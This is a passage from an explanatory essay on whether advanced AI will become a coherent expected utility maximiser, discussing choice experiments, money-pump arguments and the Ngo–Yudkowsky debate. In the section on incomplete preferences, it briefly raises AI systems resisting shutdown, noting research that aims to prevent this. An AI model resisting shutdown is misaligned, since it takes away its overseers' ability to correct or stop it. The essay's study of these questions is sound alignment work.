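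Researchers who study resource rationality go further and try to explain apparent biases as good uses of limited computation. Habits, for example, save people from planning the same trip to work every morning. People also tend to overweight extreme events, which may be sensible when they can consider only a few possibilities and the extreme ones matter most. On this view, an agent that spent 40 hours making its shopping preferences consistent to save £20 a year would be less rational than one that left them alone.

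Bounded rationality is a weaker argument for partly coherent AI than it may appear. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, most models of resource rationality still give the person a utility function and only add a penalty for computation. Someone who fits such a model is approximately a strict maximiser, and falls short through miscalculation. If people answer the disease question inconsistently because they don't stop to do the subtraction, an AI that can do it instantly would not be inconsistent in this way.

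Preferences can also be incomplete, which means that a person finds neither of two options better but doesn't find them equally good either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who may have such preferences because they must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. We can test for this by adding £100 to one option. If the two were equally good, the money should settle the choice, but it probably wouldn't. Experimenters have also found such preferences in practice. More computing power would help the person predict life in each country, but they might still have no fixed rate at which they would trade money for freedom.

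### From humans to AI

The human case suggests an argument about what a sharp left turn would produce:

1. Humans went through something like a sharp left turn.
2. They came out of it partly coherent.
3. An AI's sharp left turn would resemble the human one in the ways that affect coherence.
4. An AI might therefore come out partly coherent too.

Soares's evolution analogy supports the first premise, since human abilities jumped far ahead of those of other animals while human goals diverged from reproduction. With machines, humans now fly faster, fly higher and carry more cargo than any other species. The experiments on choice support the second premise, and Soares has made a similar point about how imperfectly humans follow the rules of good reasoning.

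The first two premises are enough to show that a partly coherent agent can transform the world. Whether an AI is likely to become such an agent depends on the third premise.

One reply is that humans are only just intelligent enough to build a civilisation. If a species starts to build one as soon as it is intelligent enough, we should expect the first such species to be full of flaws. An AI might become far more intelligent than humans, and so might be much more coherent.

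Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) includes a calculation that supports this reply, although Pope, an AI researcher, rejects Soares's use of evolution. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn passes to the next generation through culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Once culture began advancing this quickly, evolution had almost no time to refine the human mind further.

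The same calculation also supports the view that a sharp left turn would produce a partly coherent agent. If human brains have hardly changed since culture took off, then people went from stone tools to spacecraft by accumulating knowledge, with roughly the preferences they started with. An engineer who can design a rocket may still give both of the common Allais answers, which together violate expected utility theory. Human capability grew enormously without any comparable growth in coherence that we know of. However, we can't learn from human history what happens when someone improves the mind itself, which AI developers do with each new model.

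### How often people correct themselves

Another reply is that people correct their inconsistencies when they notice them. In 1952 Allais put his questions to Leonard Savage, an American statistician who was developing his own version of expected utility theory. Savage's answers violated the theory, but he later changed them and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If most people react like Savage, human inconsistency resembles a chess engine's miscalculations, and a more capable agent should have less of it.

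Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first explained six rules, including transitivity and independence, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it applied to a choice or to choose for themselves, knowing that this could affect their pay. About 85% opted for each rule. Participants then chose between actual lotteries selected to provoke violations. Finally, the researchers showed them each case in which they had broken a rule they had endorsed, and let them change their lottery choices, drop the rule or leave everything as it was.

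| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.)

People corrected about two thirds of their violations of transitivity but only about one third of their violations of independence, the axiom that the Allais answers break. Endorsing a rule in advance did not seem to help people follow it. Participants who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

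Some of the uncorrected violations may reflect fatigue, since participants left more of them alone towards the end of the session. But some of the corrections may just reflect willingness to follow a rule. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the reverse of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Few people chose these. In an online follow-up with 500 people, however, those who had endorsed the independence axiom and broken it changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, and those who had endorsed its reverse changed their choices to fit the reverse just as often. The online result gives little reason to think that people were recognising a mistake.

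The follow-up also included a test of whether people stop and think before giving a tempting wrong answer. Participants with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence axiom as to drop it. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. This is only a correlation, but we would expect the opposite if better reasoners were more likely to see that independence is right.

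In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) narrowed Nielsen and Rehbeck's conclusion after reanalysing the original data and running a new experiment with 451 people. They found good evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule that adding an unchosen option should not change which of the original options a person picks. They found no such evidence for independence, and suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

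Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, think that many violations are deliberate. They dropped the reversed rules, whose presence might have made the ordinary ones look more attractive, and showed people what each lottery would pay in every case. For example, one option offered a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9, while the other offered a 20% chance of €30 and a 38% chance of €9, so it was plainly worse. But the display showed a 20% chance that the better option would pay nothing when the worse one would have paid €30. In an earlier experiment with prizes of £10 and £3 instead, 42% of 90 people picked the worse option, perhaps to avoid regret.

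Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later corrected it and endorsed the rule, and as intentional if they kept the choice and rejected the rule. Of the violations they could classify, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. They deliberately used lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules, so these percentages probably don't hold for everyday decisions. Nielsen and Rehbeck's lotteries were no more typical of everyday decisions.

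The experiment with 147 people in Germany was more direct. After the first round, the researchers showed everyone an argument against their own choices. Of the 60 people who had violated expected utility theory, 32 switched to obeying it. But of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 switched to violating it after reading Allais's argument. Reflection left the share of violations at about 41% but made them more systematic, with most now following Allais's pattern.

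These experiments suggest that whether people want to correct an inconsistency depends on which axiom they violate. People who notice that their preferences are circular usually want to fix them, while many who violate independence are content to keep doing so. An AI that reflected as humans do might therefore end up with transitive preferences but still treat risk in a way that no utility function over its outcomes could represent.

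### Whether evolution is a fair model of AI training

Pope rejects the third premise, at least when the comparison is with evolution. Evolution adjusts genes, and the genes set up a brain that learns for a lifetime. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Human abilities rose sharply when culture let people keep some of that learning, and Pope argues that this explains the entire rise. AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model directly, rather than training billions of short-lived learners and discarding what they learn, so they can't make a comparable gain by preserving learning that was previously lost.

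A critic replied to Pope that animals already pass information to their young in many ways, including imitation and parental teaching, so it is surprising that such a large gain was still available. If the critic is right, human minds must also have changed, and the change might have included how they form and pursue goals. On Pope's account, the human jump in ability required no change in the coherence of anyone's preferences.

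Pope's objection weakens Soares's evidence that an AI's goals will diverge from what it was trained to do. The argument for a partly coherent AI can avoid this objection because it doesn't have to rely on evolution. Pope thinks that learning within a human lifetime is a much better model of AI training than evolution, because the brain learns throughout life from rewards and from errors in its predictions. On this comparison, the adult human corresponds to the trained AI, so the choice experiments are direct evidence about the preferences of one very capable trained system.

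In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks a related story still gives cause for concern. He imagines Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in Africa, finds that it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people playing video games and using contraception. Ev represents future programmers, and the humans represent AIs that keep learning and inventing new options for themselves.

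Ev would also find people altering the drives she gave them, taking Ozempic to reduce their appetite and Adderall to help them concentrate. Someone who enjoys eating but wants to enjoy it less has conflicting preferences, and the drug settles the conflict in favour of one of them. This kind of self-correction is selective. As Soares points out, people are not tempted to rewire themselves to eat only for the sake of reproduction, and even the cleverest, who are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, are not eager to replace their many desires with a single aim.

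Byrnes uses the story to warn that programmers may be surprised by what their AIs come to want, not to predict how consistent those wants will be. Ev gave humans many separate drives, which can conflict in a single decision, as when someone is hungry but afraid of pain. Programmers might also give an AI many drives, or they might train it on one score. Humans are not an example of a mind that learned from one score, so the comparison is little help in predicting how consistent such an AI's wants would be.

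## Whether inconsistent agents can be exploited

The argument that Shah was answering predicts that advanced AI will be a strict expected utility maximiser because inconsistency is costly. It has two premises:

1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in at least some situations.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.

If both are true, sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

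The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he traces it to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who set out to derive expected utility theory from a lack of "vulnerabilities", flaws that make an agent lose resources for no benefit. Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that point towards expected utility. He calls his demonstrations "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. But he thinks it may make sense for people to treat a powerful AI as coherent if it goes in circles only in ways too subtle for them to notice.

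Thornley checked the theorems that people cite and found that none establishes the first premise. Two resemble the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and, like it, don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Yudkowsky considers the complete class theorem, which does involve dominated strategies, the real argument for expected utility. Roughly, an agent's policy for acting on its observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which are two of the four axioms the argument has to establish.

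An agent that violates any one of the axioms is not a strict maximiser, so the first premise needs a successful money pump against violations of each one. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four axioms this way in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), and finds the arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling. He wants to show that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms, whereas the argument about AI depends on the claim that capable agents will in fact satisfy them.

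### Transitivity

Yudkowsky's pizza customer lost a penny by going round a circle of trades once, but a trader can charge for every swap and repeat the circle. Suppose an agent prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, each strongly enough to pay a few pence for the swap. It starts with vanilla and £1, then pays a penny each time to swap to strawberry, to chocolate, and back to vanilla. After 33 rounds, it has vanilla and one penny left.

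An agent that looks ahead can avoid this. Suppose it knows which three offers are coming, and that the trading stops as soon as it refuses one. If it holds chocolate, it will pay for vanilla, so accepting chocolate means ending up with vanilla and 3p less money, which is worse than keeping strawberry. The agent therefore pays a penny for strawberry and refuses chocolate. If the trader announces a fourth offer, of strawberry again, the same reasoning makes the agent refuse the first trade.

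But a trader can exploit an agent that looks ahead by making a different series of offers. The agent again starts with vanilla, and the trader offers to go away for a penny. If the agent doesn't pay, the trader will offer to swap the vanilla for chocolate for free and, if the agent refuses, to swap it for strawberry for free. The agent knows it would accept strawberry, so refusing chocolate would leave it with strawberry. It prefers chocolate to strawberry, so it would accept chocolate. Its first choice is therefore between chocolate and vanilla minus a penny. It prefers the vanilla, so it pays. It could have kept the vanilla for nothing by refusing every offer.

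To escape a money pump, the agent would have to refuse a swap it wants at the time. A commenter on Thornley's essay points out that even an agent with circular preferences can avoid every pump if it resolves never to complete one. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against such resolve. Such resolve is also odd, because whichever flavour the agent ends up with, it would rather have had another that was available.

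A money pump doesn't need a trader. Another commenter imagines an agent with circular preferences about being near apples, bananas and carrots. If it finds all three in one room, it may walk between them forever. This is a good reason to expect a capable AI not to have circular preferences about things it often deals with.

Transitivity also rules out some preferences that are not circular. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't prefer A to C. If it is indifferent between A and C, a trader can still exploit it. The agent starts with C, pays £1 to swap it for B and another £1 to swap B for A, then accepts £1 to swap A for C. It has C again but is £1 poorer.

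If the agent can't rank A and C, it may refuse that last trade. A commenter suggested letting it choose freely between A and C at the start. If it picks C, it will pay a penny for B and another for A, and end up 2p worse off than if it had picked A. Thornley replied that the agent would pick A if it knew about the later offers. But he later became less sure that we should assume an advanced AI knows which trades are coming, and accepted that this pump may give some reason to expect transitive preferences. Gustafsson's argument for transitivity assumes complete preferences, so the case for the full axiom depends partly on whether completeness holds.

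### Completeness

Suppose a collector prefers a Fabergé egg with £100 to the egg alone, but can't rank either of them against her long-lost wedding album. She starts with the egg and the £100. A dealer offers her the album for both, and she may accept because she doesn't prefer what she has to the album. The dealer then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept again because she doesn't prefer the album to the egg. She now has the egg but has lost the £100.

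The ice cream preferences required the agent to make each trade. The collector's preferences allow both swaps but require neither, so she can refuse one without acting against them. Thornley suggests a policy on which an agent never chooses an option it prefers less than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, once the collector has given up A, she will refuse A− and keep the album. Thornley argues that this policy protects an agent from every possible money pump for completeness.

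The policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from them. It could do so only if she had turned down A, the policy ruled out A−, and she preferred A− to the only other thing she could get. But she prefers A to A−, so by transitivity she would also prefer A to that other thing. Everything she could get by giving up A would then be worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and kept A. If she lacks the knowledge or the reasoning ability, Thornley says, we can blame any loss on that rather than on her preferences.

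A commenter found a case in which following the policy is a mistake. Suppose someone turns down £50 in favour of a lottery ticket that is worth more on average, and the ticket loses. If they are then offered £40 for the worthless ticket, they must refuse under the policy, because £40 is worse than the £50 they turned down. Thornley agreed, and restricted the policy to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier option was turned down.

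Other policies serve the collector less well. Wentworth suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only when it prefers what it would get. The collector would then refuse to swap A for B, so the dealer couldn't exploit her. But if the dealer was planning to offer her the egg and £150 for the album, she would miss a free £50 because she would never hold the album.

Gustafsson has a second pump that is meant to force a loss on anyone with incomplete preferences. It relies on the assumption that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, not on what it has turned down. When the dealer offers A−, the collector can get only A− or the album. She doesn't prefer the album, so taking A− can't be irrational. But the two swaps together are irrational, so Gustafsson concludes that she made her mistake when she gave up A. He generalises this into a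 rule against entering such situations, and uses it to build a pump in which the agent's preferences compel it to lose.

Thornley replies that the argument about AI needs a different assumption, that an advanced AI's choices will not depend on what it has turned down. That assumption would be false for an AI with a memory and a policy like his. People often take into account what they have turned down. Someone who has just refused £50 for a bicycle doesn't usually sell it to the same buyer for £40 five minutes later. Thornley's reply seems right for predicting an AI's behaviour, because nothing stops an AI from remembering what it gave up.

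### Whether the policy completes the preferences anyway

The policy makes the collector's preferences look more complete as she makes choices. After swapping A for the album, she will always refuse A−, as she would if she preferred the album to A−. Thornley accepts that an agent following his policy must act as if its preferences were complete once it has made a sufficiently wide variety of decisions, but he says this might take a very long time or never happen.

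Sami Petersen wrote *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) partly in answer to Wentworth and Lorell, who had argued that agents with incomplete preferences follow dominated strategies and that their subagents would agree to complete those preferences. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. Of the plans it now finds acceptable, the agent can pick any that it didn't earlier consider worse than another of them. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the results. The proof assumes only that no cycle of preferences includes a strict one, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

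Petersen then asks how many gaps such an agent would fill. He argues that it fills none if it never meets options it hadn't already considered. If new options appear, it may fill some, but he proves a limit. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank everything within a group but nothing across groups. For example, it may prefer bigger apples to smaller ones and bigger bananas to smaller ones, but be unable to rank any apple against any banana. The agent will then always have at least as many options left to choose between as there are groups. It may come to refuse a small banana because it once gave up a medium one, but it will still have no settled choice between the biggest apple and the biggest banana.

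Petersen uses the example of a hungry and thirsty mule to explain why making a choice does not fill a gap in an agent's preferences. The mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but its choice was still arbitrary.

A commenter objected that, on Petersen's account, the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The rule therefore in effect completes the agent's preferences all at once. The agent might have picked a different plan, but that is little comfort to someone who has to deal with that particular agent. The objection matters for safety because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AIs that don't resist shutdown.

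The commenter is right about any single run, but we can tell the two kinds of agent apart by running many copies. If we released a hundred of Petersen's mules, some might go to the hay and some to the water, and adding a handful of hay to the bale might not change that. Mules that were exactly indifferent would all go to the hay as soon as it became slightly better. AI developers can run this sort of test because they can start many copies of a model from the same state.

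### The replies to Thornley

Several commenters objected to Thornley's title. They said that theorems about coherent agents plainly exist, and that he could deny this only by defining a "coherence theorem" as one showing that any agent that is not an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. One critic compared this to announcing that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Such theorems show that no voting system can have every property we might want. We can question their assumptions, but they are still theorems.

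Thornley answered that people could use the term "coherence theorem" however they liked. Coherence theorems exist on a looser definition, but they do not establish the first premise. Theorems that met his definition would establish it, but there are none. The critics have a good case about the title, but it does not rescue the argument.

The same critic also thought Thornley was attacking a position that nobody held. We can easily imagine an extremely powerful AI that satisfies the axioms everywhere except in one tiny matter that never comes up. Such an AI is not a strict maximiser, but it is just as worrying. Thornley replied that he was attacking a weaker claim, that every agent that isn't a maximiser will follow a dominated strategy in at least one situation. An agent with many gaps that follows his policy is a counterexample, and it might behave quite differently from a maximiser.

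Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem. He wrote that whenever an agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and he expected an agent with no preference either way not to object. This would establish completeness, and the complete class theorem would then supply the rest of the proof. But an agent can object to a swap without preferring either good. The collector doesn't prefer the album to A−, but she refuses to swap because she remembers giving up A.

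Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, doesn't fit expected utility theory, and still isn't dominated. He suspected that Thornley's examples would resemble a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything. Thornley pointed out that a rock counts as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with the collector's preferences between A, A− and B. Yudkowsky wanted to know what this agent would do in particular situations.

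He also noted that an agent is dominated if it passes up free money, even if nobody takes money from it. This is a problem for an agent that follows Wentworth's policy, but Petersen's rule prevents it. An agent with gaps in its preferences can still accept some good offers. As another commenter said, someone who can't rank an apple against a banana can still happily trade the apple for a banana and $10,000.

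Other defenders argued that even if incomplete preferences are possible, powerful agents probably won't have them. One expected an advanced AI to think about the egg and the album until it had worked out which was more valuable. Another pointed out that we can make any agent's incomplete preferences complete by filling in the gaps, and thought that expected utility maximisers might be a simple, natural kind of agent that a search for powerful agents tends to find. A commenter who disagreed thought complete preferences were only a small fraction of the preferences an agent could have. None of these claims about what training produces or what agents do when they reflect follows from the threat of exploitation.

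### Continuity

Continuity requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of a terrible outcome in exchange for a better one. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) shows that a trader can do little harm to an agent that violates continuity. Suppose the agent won't accept even the smallest risk of some outcome C. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and it would also pay a penny to remove a risk of 1%, 0.1% or 0.0001%.

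Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. Each payment reduces the agent's risk, so the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, though the payments may look foolish. He adds that nobody has found an argument for continuity that involves a guaranteed loss. He also doubts that a capable AI would avoid quasi-exploitation. For example, an AI that promotes wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and would then pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler might ask such an AI for £100 in return for preventing infinite suffering, but the AI could consider whether the swindler was lying and whether spending the £100 elsewhere would do more to prevent it.

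Some people want AI to have absolute constraints, such as never killing anyone, that no benefit can outweigh. If an AI treated every risk of killing as forbidden, it would violate continuity, and it could hardly drive a car. Mitchell Barrington's *Absolutist AI* (2023) therefore proposes a model that tolerates small risks. The AI calculates how seriously each act is expected to violate its duties, rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some number, and picks the act with the lowest result. If acts tie, it picks the one with the highest expected value. The chance of killing someone on a drive to the supermarket rounds to zero, so the AI can treat it as an ordinary harm. Barrington proves that this kind of agent still isn't an expected value maximiser, because it breaks a principle closely related to independence.

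### Independence

Yudkowsky defends independence with a version of the Allais choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. These preferences conflict, because we can create the 45% and 50% chances by tossing a coin and offering the first pair of options only if it lands tails.

Suppose someone with these preferences can pay a penny to move a switch before or after a coin toss. Heads pays nothing. On tails, position A of the switch pays $1 million and position B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, the person is comparing a 50% chance of $1 million with a 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, they are then comparing a certain $1 million with a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny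 to move it back. They have spent two pennies to leave the switch where it started. If the coin lands heads, they have wasted one penny.

Someone who looks ahead won't pay the first penny, because they know they would move the switch back. But we can exploit them too. Suppose the switch starts at B, and before the toss we offer to glue it there for a penny. They know that without the glue they would pay to move it to A if the coin landed tails, and before the toss they consider that the worse gamble. So they pay for the glue, though they could have had the same gamble for free by leaving the switch alone. This version is harder to dismiss than the original, because it works on someone who knows every offer in advance and plans for it.

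Defenders of risk-sensitive preferences reply that the person should judge whole plans. Before the toss, the person decided that a 45% chance of $5 million was the best gamble available, and that plan included leaving the switch at B if the coin landed tails. If they stick to the plan, they need no glue and lose nothing. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that dropping the axiom does not make an agent irrational or exploitable. It suggests that the agents least inclined to change how they choose may be ones that violate independence, and cites in support updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to choose a policy at the outset and keep to it.

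The drawback of sticking to the plan is that, when the coin lands tails, the person has to turn down a guaranteed $1 million that they would take if someone offered it without the coin toss. Yudkowsky also considers the defence that people value the feeling of certainty. He accepts that they might, but doubts that a minute of that feeling is a good reason to give up a chance at another $4 million.

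In *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, Gustafsson considers a coin toss between a trip to Freedonia and a trip to Sylvania. Adding some spending money to the Freedonia trip makes the gamble better. But even Gustafsson finds that while very minimal assumptions support a weak version of independence, the versions that expected utility theory needs require notably stronger ones.

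In *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (2026), Adam Elga and Gustafsson argue that, under very general conditions, a trader can exploit agents that care whether they know the probabilities. One such agent would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture.

Barrington illustrates his own result with Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded.

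| | Chamber 1 is loaded (1%) | Another chamber is loaded (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ronnie pulls the trigger | Amber dies | Amber gets a fright |
| Ronnie doesn't pull it | Many other people die | Nothing happens |

Ronnie wouldn't pull the trigger if he knew whether chamber 1 was loaded. If it was, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger, and if it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But he doesn't know, and if a 1% risk of killing is small enough to round to zero, he should pull the trigger to protect the other people.

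We can try to exploit Ronnie by offering to tell him which chamber is loaded. He now thinks pulling the trigger is best, but he knows he wouldn't pull it if he found out, so he would pay a penny to stay ignorant. This looks like paying for glue, but the free alternative is to find out and pull the trigger anyway. If chamber 1 turned out to be loaded, he would then be killing Amber knowingly, which for Ronnie is much worse than taking a 1% risk. As Barrington says, an absolutist doesn't judge acts only by their outcomes, so an agent that gives up value to keep its duties is not worse off by its own standards.

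Barrington also argues that training need not turn such an AI into a maximiser. Developers could punish it for taking a risk even when the result is good, for example when it prescribes a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient and the patient survives. They could also train one module to seek reward and another to veto its dangerous proposals. The first module would then learn not to propose acts that the second would veto. This argument answers the claim that competence must erode absolute constraints, but only if developers manage to reward the right things.

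### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

Bales accepts more of the money-pump arguments than Thornley does. He suspects that the one for completeness works when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, and says the first premise fails most clearly for the continuity axiom. He also rejects the second premise. Its defenders expect developers, market competition and AI systems themselves to put enormous effort into making AI competent, which would remove any weakness that others could exploit.

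Companies face intense competition too, but many of their boards take decisions by majority vote. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a board that can build a factory, buy a rival or pay a dividend. They rank the options as follows:

- Alice: dividend, factory, rival
- Bob: factory, rival, dividend
- Carol: rival, dividend, factory

Two of the three board members prefer the factory to the rival, two prefer the rival to the dividend, and two prefer the dividend to the factory, so the board's preferences are circular although each member's are transitive. Bales infers that either boards seldom lose much this way, or majority voting has benefits that make up for the losses. The comparison with AI is limited because a board that meets once a month gives a trader few chances to exploit it, whereas an AI that made millions of trades a day would have a much stronger reason to get rid of any circular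 preferences.

Being exploitable in principle does no harm by itself. To exploit the ice cream agent, a trader has to know its strange preferences, have all three flavours and want to take its money. Bales adds that people mostly exploit each other in other ways, such as fraud, threats and better information. An AI with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose money to someone who understands the stock market better.

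Removing every inconsistency would also take effort that developers could instead use to teach the AI about finance, which might protect it better. Satisfying all the axioms in a detailed model of the world takes more computation than any agent could carry out, so a real AI can at best approximate them. Bales judges that the drawbacks of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits.

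Like Shah, he points out that even if the argument succeeded, we could infer nothing from it about what an AI would do unless we knew something about its utility function.

Bales accepts the weaker conclusion that the threat of exploitation will probably make an AI more like an expected utility maximiser than it would otherwise be, especially in situations that it often meets and in which others are likely to take advantage of it. The resemblance may still not be very close. This is compatible with much of what Yudkowsky says, since he also expects only approximate coherence. They differ most over how much inconsistency would remain, which money pump arguments can't establish.

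### How much support each axiom gets

The argument is strongest against circular preferences, which can leave an agent worse off even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Looking ahead does not reliably protect the agent. The argument supports the rest of transitivity less firmly.

The argument for independence is good if an AI judges each choice only by what can still happen, since such an AI would pay for the glue. It is weak against an AI that chooses whole plans and keeps to them, or one that cares about how it acts as well as about results. Which of these an AI does will depend on how people build and train it. The argument for completeness is weak because an agent can avoid exploitation just by remembering what it turned down. The argument for continuity doesn't produce a sure loss.

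This order partly matches Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, in which people corrected violations of transitivity more often than violations of independence. An AI could therefore learn to avoid every sure loss and still be only partly coherent. Its preferences might never form a cycle, but it might have no fixed rate at which it would trade some of its goals for others, and it might refuse certain acts whatever the benefit.

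## Whether training selects for a single consistent goal

The threat of exploitation doesn't settle which kind of agent developers will get, so the answer depends first on what training produces, before the AI has examined its own goals. Soares's attractor argument leaves open whether general competence brings one consistent goal with it. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this question in 2021 in a series of online conversations that Soares moderated. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any of his replies as his main argument, because his replies depend on what the other person doubts.

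### Searching for actions that work

Ngo suggested that developers might build AIs that understand the world much better than people do but are much less agentic. A system that learned mostly by making predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. It might become far better than any human at proving theorems, for example, without having goals about anything outside mathematics.

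Yudkowsky replied that hard problems have a common structure. Solving one means finding an action whose result gets a high score. In symbols, the solver looks for an action a that makes

S(R(a))

as high as possible, where R(a) is the result of the action and S is the score of that result. For an engineer, a might be the design of a bridge, R(a) how the bridge behaves under load, and S a measure of safety and cost. For a mathematician, a is a series of steps and S depends on whether they prove the theorem.

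Because of this shared structure, Yudkowsky expects training on one kind of problem to produce skill at others. He compared an AI that can do science but can't pursue goals in the world to a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Developers might teach a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but training it to drive red ones well would also give it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. Humans likewise design cars using abilities that evolved for other purposes, because no part of the brain is specialised for car design. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson that AI abilities would generalise across subjects, and he noted that the language model GPT-3 generalised even more than he had predicted.

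He allowed for some exceptions. For example, an AI might prove a single theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a huge number of shallow patterns, without learning to reason about mathematics as deeply as people do. He thought GPT-3 also worked largely through shallow patterns.

AI researchers have since proved part of this for simple agents. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents that can observe their whole environment and never choose at random. If such an agent does well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good model of how its actions change the environment. The variety of goals matters because an agent can succeed on a simple task by always taking the same action, without predicting anything.

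The theorem supports Yudkowsky's view of R, the part of the search that predicts results, but it gives no reason to think that S stays the same from one problem to the next. The agent in the theorem succeeds at every goal in the family, so it uses a different S for each one.

### Ngo's doubts about utility theory

Ngo agreed that an AI that chose its actions very largely for their consequences would be very dangerous. In his second conversation with Yudkowsky, he questioned how much we can infer from this about the AIs that come before it. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable. Yudkowsky had written a great deal about this idea, but deep learning then produced powerful AI without it. Ngo concluded that even powerful abstractions become messy in the real world, which usually makes them less applicable.

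Yudkowsky answered that his argument about self-improvement could still be correct, and that something else had happened first. Ngo replied that a forecast needs the further premise that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this. Predicting a strict maximiser requires the same premise. Even if a perfect problem-solver would maximise expected utility, we still need a reason to think that AIs will come close to that ideal before they are capable enough to be dangerous.

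Ngo also asked about an agent that turns down money because of a concept such as honour. Yudkowsky said that an observer might be able to see honour as a way of steering towards some later result, such as the better deals that come with a reputation for honesty. Ngo objected that people often don't think of such concepts that way. Many feel they must not kill, whatever the consequences. Yudkowsky thinks this only shows that people lack insight into how their own minds work. He thinks "the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple", and that simple patterns generalise widely.

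Even if honour survived only because it led to good results, a person could still value it separately from those results, and may refuse a dishonest deal even when nobody could ever find out. Explaining how a value arose doesn't tell us how the agent will trade it off against money, which we need to know to find a utility function.

Yudkowsky recommended learning why expected utility matters by working through a few dozen choices that seem to violate it and finding a way to pump money from the person who makes each one. The exercise would be persuasive for circular preferences, but Petersen's agents have incomplete preferences and would avoid every such money pump.

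Ngo then asked whether the theory's successful predictions in economics were important evidence for it. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. But the people who planned the Moon landings presumably had preferences about as inconsistent as everyone else's, so the programme is weak evidence that capable agents are consistent.

Ngo's optimism depended partly on how developers were training AI at the time. GPT-3 could do some reasoning after learning only to predict text. He said he would be significantly less optimistic if language models first had to practise in complex reinforcement learning environments. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores an AI's attempts at tasks, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so AI has moved some way towards the situation that worried him.

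### Many values for many contexts

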